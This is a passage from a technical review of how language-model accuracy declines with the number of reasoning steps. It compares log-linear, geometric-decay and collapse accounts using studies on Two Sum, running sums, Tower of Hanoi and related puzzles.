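Ding and colleagues varied the length of the list in Two Sum, a problem in which the model must give the positions of the two numbers that add up to a target. QwQ's accuracy fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the list's length, with an R-squared of 0.975, until it reached zero at 1,000 items. Because only the list changed, differences between problems can't explain this trend. The reference solution runs about three lines of code per number, so plotting accuracy against executed lines would shift the curve by about half a decade without changing its shape.

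98% of QwQ's equations were correct, and it failed mainly at retrieval. The researchers separate index errors (right pair, wrong positions) from full errors (pair not found). In one trace with an index error, QwQ skipped the number at position 75 and wrote the number from position 76 in its place, which put every later position off by one. In one full error, the target was 1,973, and the list had 31,753 at position 156 and −29,780 at position 382. At position 382, QwQ correctly worked out that it needed 31,753, then wrote that this number was not in the list. Most errors on short lists were index errors, but full errors became the majority as the lists grew.

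This result doesn't fit well with the view that long tasks fail because errors accumulate. Zhang and colleagues state that geometric decay assumes every step must succeed for the answer to be correct, but Two Sum doesn't meet that assumption. If QwQ miscalculates the number that would pair with the one at position 20, but the correct pair is at positions 156 and 382, the error usually doesn't affect the answer.

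If every equation had to be right, a 98% success rate on each would give 13% accuracy on a list of 100 numbers. Arithmetic errors alone would leave accuracy at 98% for a list of any length if only the equation at the answer mattered. Since accuracy falls to zero, something other than arithmetic must get worse as the list grows. Ding and colleagues conclude that it is retrieval, because a longer list makes the one look-up that matters harder. On their account, the number of other look-ups does not matter.

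However, the claim that errors don't accumulate in this task is too strong. The skipped number at position 75 is the kind of early error that makes a later answer wrong. To give the right positions, QwQ has to keep count up to the second number of the pair. If it skipped one number in 500 on average and never noticed, it would still have the right count 82% of the time at position 100, but only 25% at position 700. A false match early in the list can also end the search with a wrong answer. Accumulation could therefore explain many of the index errors, though it doesn't explain why QwQ fails to find a number it has already listed.

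The token limit may also contribute to the zero at 1,000 items. QwQ uses about 20 tokens per number in the lines that Ding and colleagues quote from its traces, so one pass through the list would take about 20,000 tokens. A second pass would exceed the limit of 32,000.

### Retrieval among similar items

Language models can usually find a single fact in a long text, so Ding and colleagues blame the failures in Two Sum on having to retrieve repeatedly during a long chain of reasoning. Separate research suggests another cause, the hundreds of similar numbers that build up in a Two Sum trace.

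Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of paired words in which the same keys kept receiving new values. The key "visual art", for example, might be paired with Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat. At the end, the model had to state the latest value of each key. The stream mixed 46 keys at random, and each key received between 3 and 400 values. Accuracy, the share of keys answered correctly, fell in an approximately straight line against the logarithm of the number of values per key. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same key. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which older information makes newer information harder to recall.

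This is the closest parallel to the Two Sum result, and at first it also seems to support step counts. A program that reads the stream once and stores each new value would execute a number of lines proportional to the stream's length, so its line count would give the same straight line.

A second experiment by Wang and Sun undermines that reading. They kept the stream the same length and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Accuracy again fell roughly in a straight line, this time against the logarithm of the number of keys reported. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly 100% with two keys and less than 5% with 46.

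The number of required steps hardly changed. A simple program would run one line to read each pair, one to check whether its key is wanted, and a third to store the value if it is. Going from 2 keys to 46 raises the total by about half, or a sixth of a decade on the log scale. Losing 95 points over that range is far steeper than o1's loss on LongReasonArena, which was about 20 points per decade. In this experiment, accuracy is predicted by the amount of competing information, not the line count.

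The order of the items matters too. When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead of mixing them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to near zero. So more updates don't always produce a straight-line decline. A later study of 39 models, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), reports that sessions under heavy proactive interference split into two groups, one that holds up and one that fails. Average accuracy across such sessions could fall smoothly even if it did so in few individual sessions.

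These findings come mainly from models that answer without long reasoning. Wang and Sun left reasoning models out of their analysis of model size because most tests of those models took too long to finish. Their explanation is plausible for Two Sum, but testing it would require varying how similar the numbers in QwQ's lists are while keeping the length constant.

### Word Search

Ding and colleagues used a second problem, Word Search, to study backtracking. The model receives a grid of letters and a word, and must trace the word through neighboring cells without using any cell twice. The original LeetCode problem requires only saying whether the word is in the grid, which a model could guess, so the researchers asked for the path. They kept the grid size fixed and varied the word length.

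QwQ's accuracy fell in a straight line against word length, with an R-squared of 0.961, and the model did poorly once words reached 20 letters. The length axis is linear rather than logarithmic, so this relationship seems to differ from the one for the whole benchmark.

The two results agree if the work of searching grows exponentially with the length of the word. Let a word of L letters take c × bᴸ steps, where c is a constant and b is the factor by which each extra letter multiplies the work. Then

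log(steps) = log(c) + L × log(b)

and a straight line against L is also a straight line against the logarithm of the steps. Suppose accuracy falls by 80 points between 4 letters and 20. If each letter doubles the work, the 16 extra letters cover 4.8 decades, and the slope is about −17 points per decade, close to the benchmark's. But if the work is merely proportional to the word's length, the same loss takes place over 0.7 of a decade. The average slope is then −114 points per decade, and the points no longer lie on a straight line against the logarithm.

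The work grows exponentially only if the grid contains many false trails. After the first letter, a path has at most three unused neighbors. In a grid of random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, each neighbor matches the next letter with probability 1/26, so there are about 0.1 accidental matches per step. Nearly all wrong turns therefore end immediately, and the work grows roughly in proportion to the word's length. Exponential growth requires an average of more than one matching neighbor per step, which would take a grid with only about two different letters or one with many false trails planted in it.

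The example that Ding and colleagues print suggests that their grids had at least some planted trails. QwQ took a wrong turn after the fourth letter, matched four more letters, and then got stuck. If it read the grid correctly, a false trail of that length would arise by chance at fewer than one fork in 8,000. But one such trail doesn't establish exponential growth. Running the reference solution on each grid and counting its lines would show whether growth is exponential, but the published plot shows accuracy only against word length.

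The traces make it doubtful that QwQ's own search grew exponentially. Ding and colleagues found that it explored an average of only 4.9 distinct paths, counting each sequence of at least three neighboring cells that matched the start of the word and wasn't part of a longer such sequence. In the printed example, QwQ kept returning to the same two dead ends and never tried the neighboring cell that led to the answer. If a longer word creates more forks, a model that backtracks this poorly has more chances to miss the right one. Accuracy could then fall steadily with word length, however many steps the full search takes.

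Accuracy can also easily appear to fall in a straight line over a short range. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) fits lines to accuracy against the number of arithmetic operations, also on an ordinary axis, but uses only problems with two, three or four operations. It leaves out longer problems because several of the accuracy curves flatten near zero there, and it presents the slopes as descriptions of that range, not as a law. The same caution seems right for Word Search, whose words cover a much narrower range than the four orders of magnitude in LongReasonArena.

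One way to avoid the ambiguity is to plot accuracy against the size of the search. *ZebraLogic* (2025) groups its logic puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, by the number of possible arrangements. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has (3!)⁴ = 1,296 arrangements, and one with four houses and three attributes has (4!)³ = 13,824, although both grids have 12 cells. Accuracy fell steeply as the number of arrangements grew. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, solved 22.5% of the medium puzzles, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. But the number of arrangements is at best a loose guide to the number of steps required, because a solver who makes good deductions rules out most arrangements without examining them.

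### Straight lines in other units

Outside LongReasonArena, the best-known fit of this kind uses human time instead of steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how long people take to complete a set of software tasks and how often AI agents succeed at them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that regressing the success rate, averaged over all the models, on the logarithm of human time gives an R-squared of about 0.80. Like a line count, human time doesn't depend on the models under test. But it includes reading, planning and looking things up as well as carrying out steps, so the result supports a law about required steps only indirectly.

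Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, shows that the same results also fit a rival account, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. The success rate then declines exponentially with the length of the task, as it would if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole.

Researchers use the name "log-linear" for two different curves. Ding and colleagues and Wang and Sun use it for accuracy that falls in a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic. *seqBench* (2025), a set of tasks with an adjustable number of sequential steps, uses it for geometric decay, which is a straight line when accuracy is on a logarithmic axis and the number of steps is on an ordinary one. *seqBench* found this decay in every model it tested and attributes it to errors that arise more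 or less independently at each step.

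## Second view: every step risks an error, so accuracy decays geometrically

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It then completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability

A(n) = pⁿ

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which accuracy has dropped to a chosen level s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

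H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step success rate | Steps at 80% accuracy | Steps at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above it and about ten times the horizon. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.693 / (1 − p), and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 adds about 69 steps, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.905 adds about a third of a step. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, even though it looks trivial on such a test.

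The formula requires p to be the same at every step and every error to be fatal. It doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent, though most accounts say it does. Let p be the chance of getting a step right when all the earlier steps were right. If every error is fatal, accuracy is exactly the product of these chances, whatever the model does after its first error. Geometric decay therefore means a constant hazard rate of 1 − p.

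### Planted errors in the running sum

Sinha and colleagues used the running sum to test whether p stays constant. In one version, the model receives one word per turn and must reply with the new total, without written reasoning. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If p were constant, it would have to be as low as about 95.5% to produce that many failures.

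The researchers also measured turn accuracy, the share of turns on which a model updates its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy should stay level if p is constant, but it fell as the runs went on. Models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they had no total to keep, but they did worse when they had to look up a number and maintain the total at the same time.

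A model's accuracy per turn might fall because the conversation gets longer or because its own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

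Self-conditioning can't make accuracy fall faster than pⁿ in this task, because it starts only after a mistake, when the run has already failed. A decline in per-step accuracy on a history without errors can make accuracy fall faster, but that decline nearly disappeared in the largest models over 100 turns. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where a model could still repair an error, because it makes the later steps less reliable.

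Qwen3 models with thinking turned on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to continue patterns in its context, and the test removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when asked to reason step by step. The planted errors were all in the answers to earlier turns, so the experiment didn't test how a thinking model responds to an error in the reasoning trace it is currently writing.

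The researchers also gave reasoning models the whole list in one turn and searched for the longest list that each model got right at least 80% of the time. In September 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models managed no more than six. If decay is geometric, GPT-5 made about one fatal error in 9,750 steps and Claude one in 1,940, and their 50% horizons were about 6,800 and 1,300 steps. But one point per model isn't enough to tell whether the curve is geometric. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers used only 20 to 50 lists for these models. With 50 lists, a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 66% to 90%.

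A model can add a list in any order, for instance in groups of ten, so the sum may not require sequential steps. The researchers therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which computer scientists generally believe are harder to compute in parallel, and found a similar pattern. They also split a fixed number of additions into many short turns or a few long ones. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma 3 12B did better at either extreme than in between. The number of required steps stayed the same, so p depends on how the evaluator presents the steps as well as on the steps themselves.

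### Whether the error rate is constant

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate rises with depth. Their main task is to put a row of up to 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbors, and they measure depth as the fewest swaps that will do it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30. Under geometric decay, tripling the depth should cube the accuracy, which gives 47%. The researchers fitted an error rate that starts at 2% and grows by 0.1 points per step:

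A(d) ≈ exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

This gives an accuracy of 78% at depth 10 and 35% at depth 30. A statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected a constant error rate in favor of the extra squared term.

The test shows that accuracy falls faster than pⁿ on these puzzles, but not that a model becomes less reliable as it works. The model has to find the swaps as well as carry them out, and finding them probably gets harder as the shortest solution gets longer. Accuracy would then fall faster than pⁿ even if each swap carried the same risk of error. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the error rates from the overall accuracy curve rather than measuring them at individual steps.

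Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured the hazard rate directly, because overall accuracy falls whether the hazard is constant or rising. Serval tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a counter that goes up by one, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

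Over 20 runs, the three parts of the task behaved quite differently:

| Part of the task | Hazard per step |
|---|---|
| Counter | no errors in 8,000 steps |
| Copying and adding | between 0.37% and 0.49% throughout |
| Recognizing duplicates | 0.19% before step 200, 1.1% after it |

A second machine gave similar results for the counter and for duplicates. So a constant chance of error at each step describes some operations fairly well and others poorly, even within a single run.

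Errors in checking for duplicates probably rose more because the steps got harder than because the model became less reliable during the run. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. Some of the extra errors were missed duplicates of codes from 150 or 300 records back, which could occur only late in the run. Others were false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. At step 300, the model has to compare a code with up to 299 earlier ones, so one counted step involves more work than it did at the start.

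The surrounding text also affects accuracy. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant prose before each record, the counter that had never failed went wrong in all 20 runs, even though the number of required steps was the same.

### A few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) came close to the conditions the formula assumes. Models solved puzzles one move at a time, each in a separate call that contained only the rules, the known strategy and the current position. Earlier mistakes and a growing context therefore could not influence the model, and nothing prompted it to go back and correct a move.

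In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 14% of runs. With 12 pieces on each side, which takes 168 moves, it failed in all 50 runs. If the error rate were the same for every move, we would expect the 14% to fall only to about 10%, or five successes in 50 runs.

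Uneven error rates make an average misleading. Take a task with 168 steps, of which 163 have a success rate of 99.9% and five have a rate of 40%. The average success rate is 98.1%, and raising it to the power of 168 predicts an accuracy of about 4%. Multiplying the actual rates gives 0.9%. The average always predicts too high an accuracy unless all the rates are equal. With rates this uneven, accuracy depends less on how many steps a task has than on how many hard ones it includes. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard moves mostly differed between models, so an evaluator can't simply give them more weight in the count.

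If hard steps become rarer as tasks get longer, accuracy can fall more slowly than pⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) develops this idea for tokens. It cites an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context or general knowledge, and argues that errors concentrate in them. But if that share is the same at every length, the number of risky tokens grows in proportion to the length, and accuracy still decays geometrically, though more slowly.

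Accuracy no longer decays geometrically with length if the number of risky steps grows only with the logarithm of length. Suppose each tenfold increase in length adds two risky steps, each with a 90% success rate, so that accuracy is multiplied by 0.81. A model that scores 81% at 10 steps then scores 66% at 100, 53% at 1,000 and 43% at 10,000. On a logarithmic axis this is close to the straight line that Ding and colleagues report, although every failure comes from an error at a single step. We don't know whether risky steps become rarer in this way as real tasks get longer, and the 9% figure isn't enough to tell.

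### What a rank correlation can show

Zhang and colleagues state geometric decay as a law for an ideal reasoning model. With κ for the minimum number of steps, it reads

A = exp(−λκ)

which is the same as pⁿ with λ = −ln(p). Since they couldn't compute κ, they tested two consequences of this law and of their hypothesis about reasoning length. Questions that need more steps should have longer traces and lower accuracy. And if two questions are unrelated, the accuracy on both together should be the product of the separate accuracies. They prove that the two properties of accuracy, with some technical conditions, imply the exponential law.

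They tested the first consequence on their 40 seed questions, in which variant N applies the same update N times. They ran ten open models, with eight attempts per question, and averaged the results at each variant number. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. The correlation of variant number with reasoning length was between 0.88 and 0.995, and its correlation with the logarithm of accuracy was between −0.87 and −0.98.

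These are strong correlations, and they show that accuracy falls fairly steadily as the updates are repeated. They can't show that it falls exponentially. Any curve that only ever goes down has a rank correlation of exactly −1, as all three of these invented models do:

| Number of updates | Geometric decay | Straight line in the logarithm | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 45% | 94% |
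| 20 | 36% | 30% | 2% |
| 30 | 21% | 21% | 1% |

Taking the logarithm of accuracy makes no difference, because it leaves the order of the numbers unchanged. A proper test would plot the logarithm of accuracy against the number of updates and check for a straight line. If accuracy decays geometrically, going from 10 updates to 20 multiplies it by the same factor as going from 20 to 30. In the invented example, this happens only in the geometric column, where the factor is 0.6 both times.

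The multiplication rule is a sharper test. Zhang and colleagues took 250 pairs of questions from MATH500, a set of competition problems, always pairing different subjects such as algebra and geometry. They asked each model the two questions separately and then together. Under the rule, a model that gets one right 80% of the time and the other 70% should get both right 56% of the time. To score each model, they added up the gaps between the predicted and actual log accuracies and divided by the total size of the predicted log accuracies. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and a score of 1 means the gaps are as large as the predictions, as when a model that should get both right 56% of the time does so 31% of the time. The ten models scored between 0.69 and 2.37, and the researchers conclude that current models fail the test.

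Part of this failure is probably sampling noise. If a model's true accuracy were 90% on every question and 81% on every pair, it would obey the rule exactly, but with only eight attempts at each, noise alone would give it a score of almost 0.9. Four of the ten models scored lower than that, so their scores are only weak evidence that they break the rule. They don't show that the four obey it either, because the amount of noise depends on how hard the questions are. The other six scored between 1.17 and 2.37, which is harder to explain by noise. But even these scores depend on what number is substituted for zero when a model gets all eight attempts wrong, because zero has no logarithm.

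In one example, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered a counting question and a polynomial question correctly in all eight attempts at each. When it had to answer both together, it succeeded in only two of eight attempts. It averaged 2,177 and 3,547 tokens on the separate questions but only 732 on the pair. It had skipped most of the work, so its errors had little to do with the number of steps required.

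Zhang and colleagues then trained this model on examples in which the solution to a pair was about as long as the two separate solutions combined. On the same pair, it now wrote 4,300 tokens and succeeded in seven of eight attempts. Its overall score on the multiplication test fell from 2.37 to 0.69. So the model had failed largely because of how it spread its effort, which training could change. The law describes an ideal model, so the researchers can treat such failures as faults in the model, but an evaluator predicting real accuracy from a step count can't treat them that way.

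### Fitted rates on three tasks

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimated p from accuracy at ten depths, from 5 to 50 steps. It used 6,000 trials on five older models that answer without extended reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In one task, the model applies rotations, swaps and shifts to a 3 × 3 grid. In another, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and after each new alliance or rivalry the model must work out every relation that follows.

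For each model and task, the researchers chose the value of p that made the observed results most likely. Claude's p was 0.987 for the variables, 0.929 for the grid and 0.863 for the alliances, which correspond to 50% horizons of about 53, 9 and 5 steps. Step counts are therefore a guide to difficulty across tasks only if the steps are comparable.

The researchers' own figures for accuracy by depth don't support their claim that the geometric curve fits in every case. The table compares observed accuracy, from 40 trials at each depth, with the accuracy predicted from the fitted p.

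| Steps | Claude, variables: observed / predicted | Claude, grid: observed / predicted | DeepSeek, variables: observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% / 94% | 58% / 69% | 38% / 79% |
| 10 | 90% / 88% | 25% / 48% | 30% / 63% |
| 20 | 68% / 77% | 8% / 23% | 53% / 40% |
| 30 | 58% / 68% | 10% / 11% | 35% / 25% |
| 40 | 58% / 59% | 8% / 5% | 18% / 16% |
| 50 | 55% / 52% | 10% / 3% | 13% / 10% |

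Geometric decay fits Claude's results on the variable task well. On the grid task, Claude did much worse than predicted on short tasks and somewhat better on the longest, by more than chance would explain. DeepSeek did better with 20 variable updates than with 5, which no value of p can produce. Formatting mistakes don't account for this, because DeepSeek made about 22 of them in the variable task, while its total shortfall at 5 and 10 steps was about 30 answers.

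The alliance task causes a different problem. Claude's horizon of 4.7 steps implies accuracy close to 50% at 5 steps, the shortest length tested, but its accuracy there was 35%. Matching that point would require a p of about 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps. The steps also seem to get bigger. Averaged over the models, responses used about 26 tokens per step at 5 steps and 86 at 50, while in the grid task the average fell from 37 to 30. A new alliance in a crowded network has more consequences to work out, so there is little reason to expect p to stay constant.

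Chapra and colleagues consider pⁿ too optimistic because an error corrupts everything after it. But they define p as the chance of a correct step from a correct state, and they treat an error as permanent, so what happens after the first error doesn't change the chance of success.

Their traces show a bias in the opposite direction. In 14.5% of all correct answers, the model had made an error in at least one intermediate step. For Claude, the share was 8% on the variable task and 56% on the alliance task. The alliance task asks only about the relation between two agents, so a guess has a fair chance of being right. The researchers checked 20 of these answers for a valid alternative line of reasoning and found none. Such answers raise accuracy above the chance of getting every step right, most noticeably on long tasks, where pⁿ is close to zero. Claude's accuracy on the alliance task stayed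 between 0% and 8% at every depth from 15 to 50, with no further decline.

Reasoning models can have far lower error rates. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) asks models to decide whether two items are equivalent, given a list of other equivalences. Reasoning models stayed below 1% error, but their error rate rose slightly as the chains got longer, which the paper attributes to compounding errors. The data are consistent with that explanation but are a weak test of it, because when errors are this rare, pⁿ is almost the same as the straight line 1 − n(1 − p), and many other curves would look the same.

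### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written procedures that begin with two numbers. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, and the model must return the last one. Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95. If every step had the same success rate p, the 5-step accuracy would put p at about 0.91, and accuracy at 95 steps would be 0.015%.

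Some of this gap arises because the average combines models and tasks with very different error rates. Accuracy was 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. It fell another 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the previous one. The procedure had the same number of lines in each case.

Some long procedures also have shortcuts. The evaluators round answers to three decimal places, and in one set of inputs all the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Repeatedly multiplying such numbers usually gives 0.000 well before step 95, so a model can answer correctly without doing most of the steps.

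Wrong steps explain only part of the decline. Between 5 and 95 steps, the share of responses that contained a readable answer fell by 25 points, while accuracy fell by 43. As the procedure got longer, models also more often wrote out fewer steps than it required. A missing answer counts as an error, but the model may have run out of room or stopped early, and a fixed risk per calculation doesn't describe either case.

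### Recovery from errors

Panda and colleagues found that models almost never gave a correct answer after a wrong one. Counting a response as correct if any of its answers was right raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points. This comparison misses errors that a model corrected before giving its first answer, and a reasoning model probably does most of its checking before that point.

Serval tested recovery by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message included a reminder of the right value, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery in agents, which work through a task over many turns using software tools. Agents using Qwen3-8B later recovered from about 19% of their wrong steps, as judged by another language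 model, and fixed every error in 14% of the runs that contained any.

Recovery lengthens the horizon but doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve. If a model corrects each error with probability r, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.99 and r = 0.19, the 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 85. With r = 0.9, it grows to 693. Accuracy still decays geometrically in both cases, because the chance of an uncorrected error is the same at every step. To produce the slower decline that Ding and colleagues report, the chance of correction would have to rise as tasks got longer.

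Developers can also add error recovery outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into single steps and has a model answer each one repeatedly until one answer leads the others by k votes. Suppose each step has only two possible answers, and each vote is independent and right 99% of the time. The wrong answer then wins about 1 time in 99ᵏ. With a required lead of three votes, a million steps all succeed 36% of the time, and with a lead of four, 99% of the time. The required lead therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

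Success on a long task is not in itself evidence against pⁿ. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before, with repeated sampling to make the arithmetic reliable. The paper presents this as a challenge to the "pⁿ wall", but a model with a 99.9% success rate per call would complete all 196 calls 82% of the time.

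Voting fails where a model makes the same mistake every time. In Checkers Jumping with 12 pieces on each side, voting raised o4-mini's success rate only from 0% to 16%, because on the hardest moves most of the votes were wrong. Pushkin and Abbé then let the model work out the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, so a bad move could show up as a contradiction a few moves later. This raised the success rate to 56% with the same model and the same 168 required moves.

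## Third view: accuracy holds up, then collapses

On the third view, accuracy on a type of task declines slowly up to some level of difficulty, then drops to near zero over a narrow range and stays there. Some researchers add that models start to write less as they approach this threshold, even though the task requires more steps. If they are right, extra steps give a model more chances to make mistakes, and past some point the model also stops working through the task properly.

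### Four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple started the debate in June 2025. They chose puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules, and whose solutions a simulator could check move by move. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time.

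The researchers set the difficulty of each puzzle by its size, N.

| Puzzle | N counts | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2ᴺ − 1 | 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | checkers of each color | (N + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly proportional to N | about 3 pairs (11 moves) |
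| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N | by 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The models tested were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and o3-mini at two levels of effort. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but any illegal move made it wrong.

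The team also compared the reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek with plain versions that answer without long reasoning. On small puzzles, the plain versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones, so long reasoning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

The number of reasoning tokens rose with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was close to collapse, and then fell. The fall was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Most attempts ended well below the token limit, and Shojaee and colleagues took the models' failure to use the remaining tokens as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning.

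In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves, Claude typically made its first error around move 100. With eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first error came around move 40 or 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, Claude went wrong as early as move 4 of 11, although it almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves.

An early first error isn't evidence of a threshold, because a fixed risk of error per move would also produce one. If that risk were 1%, the first error would come around move 100 on average, whether the puzzle took 1,000 moves or 4,000. It is more telling that Claude's first error came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the solution for ten. If the difference isn't just noise, Claude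 made those opening moves less reliably in the larger puzzle, which a fixed risk per move can't explain.

### Objections and replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) is the best-known reply, and Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections is that long solutions exceed the output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. Failures above 12 disks are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their paper. But nine disks take only about 5,000 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit.

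Lawsen suggests that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that broke off a list of moves "to avoid making this too long". This could explain why models write less on large puzzles, but not why a model would make an illegal move 50 moves into a solution.

The River Crossing objection is simpler. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs can't cross, yet the original paper counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these cases, but pointed out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable case.

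Lawsen also argues that the Tower of Hanoi tests execution more than reasoning, because a simple rule gives every move. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about a model's ability to work through steps. Both points seem right, but whether step counts predict accuracy is a question about execution, and a model that can write the program may still fail to carry out its steps.

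Blocks World has a separate problem because its instructions require the shortest solution, which is hard to find in general, but the simulator accepts any valid one. As Lawsen notes, a model that follows the instructions may spend most of its effort searching for the shortest solution, even though a longer valid one would score the same.

Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checkers Jumping, to separate carrying out a method from finding one. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as it did without the algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that models fail to carry out the moves. The Checkers Jumping result is harder to interpret because the supplied algorithm is a backtracking search, which can take far more steps than the 24 moves of the solution. With the optimal strategy in its prompt, o4-mini sometimes completed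 the 143-move version that Pushkin and Abbé used, but the model and set-up were also different, so the better instructions may not explain the gain.

Other critics attributed the collapse to random sampling. A language model normally picks each token at random, choosing more likely tokens more often, so a long list of moves gives it many chances to pick a bad token. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with sampling turned off, so that it always took the most likely token. Its accuracy collapsed at eight disks, compared with nine with sampling on.

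This shows that unlucky sampling isn't the main cause of the errors, but it reveals little about the shape of the curve. The Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position for each number of disks. Without sampling, a model should give the same answer on every attempt, so its accuracy at each size will be either 0% or 100%, and the drop will look sudden whatever caused the error.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. This kept every answer short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from four disks on. The copies often made only legal moves but went back and forth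 without finishing the puzzle.

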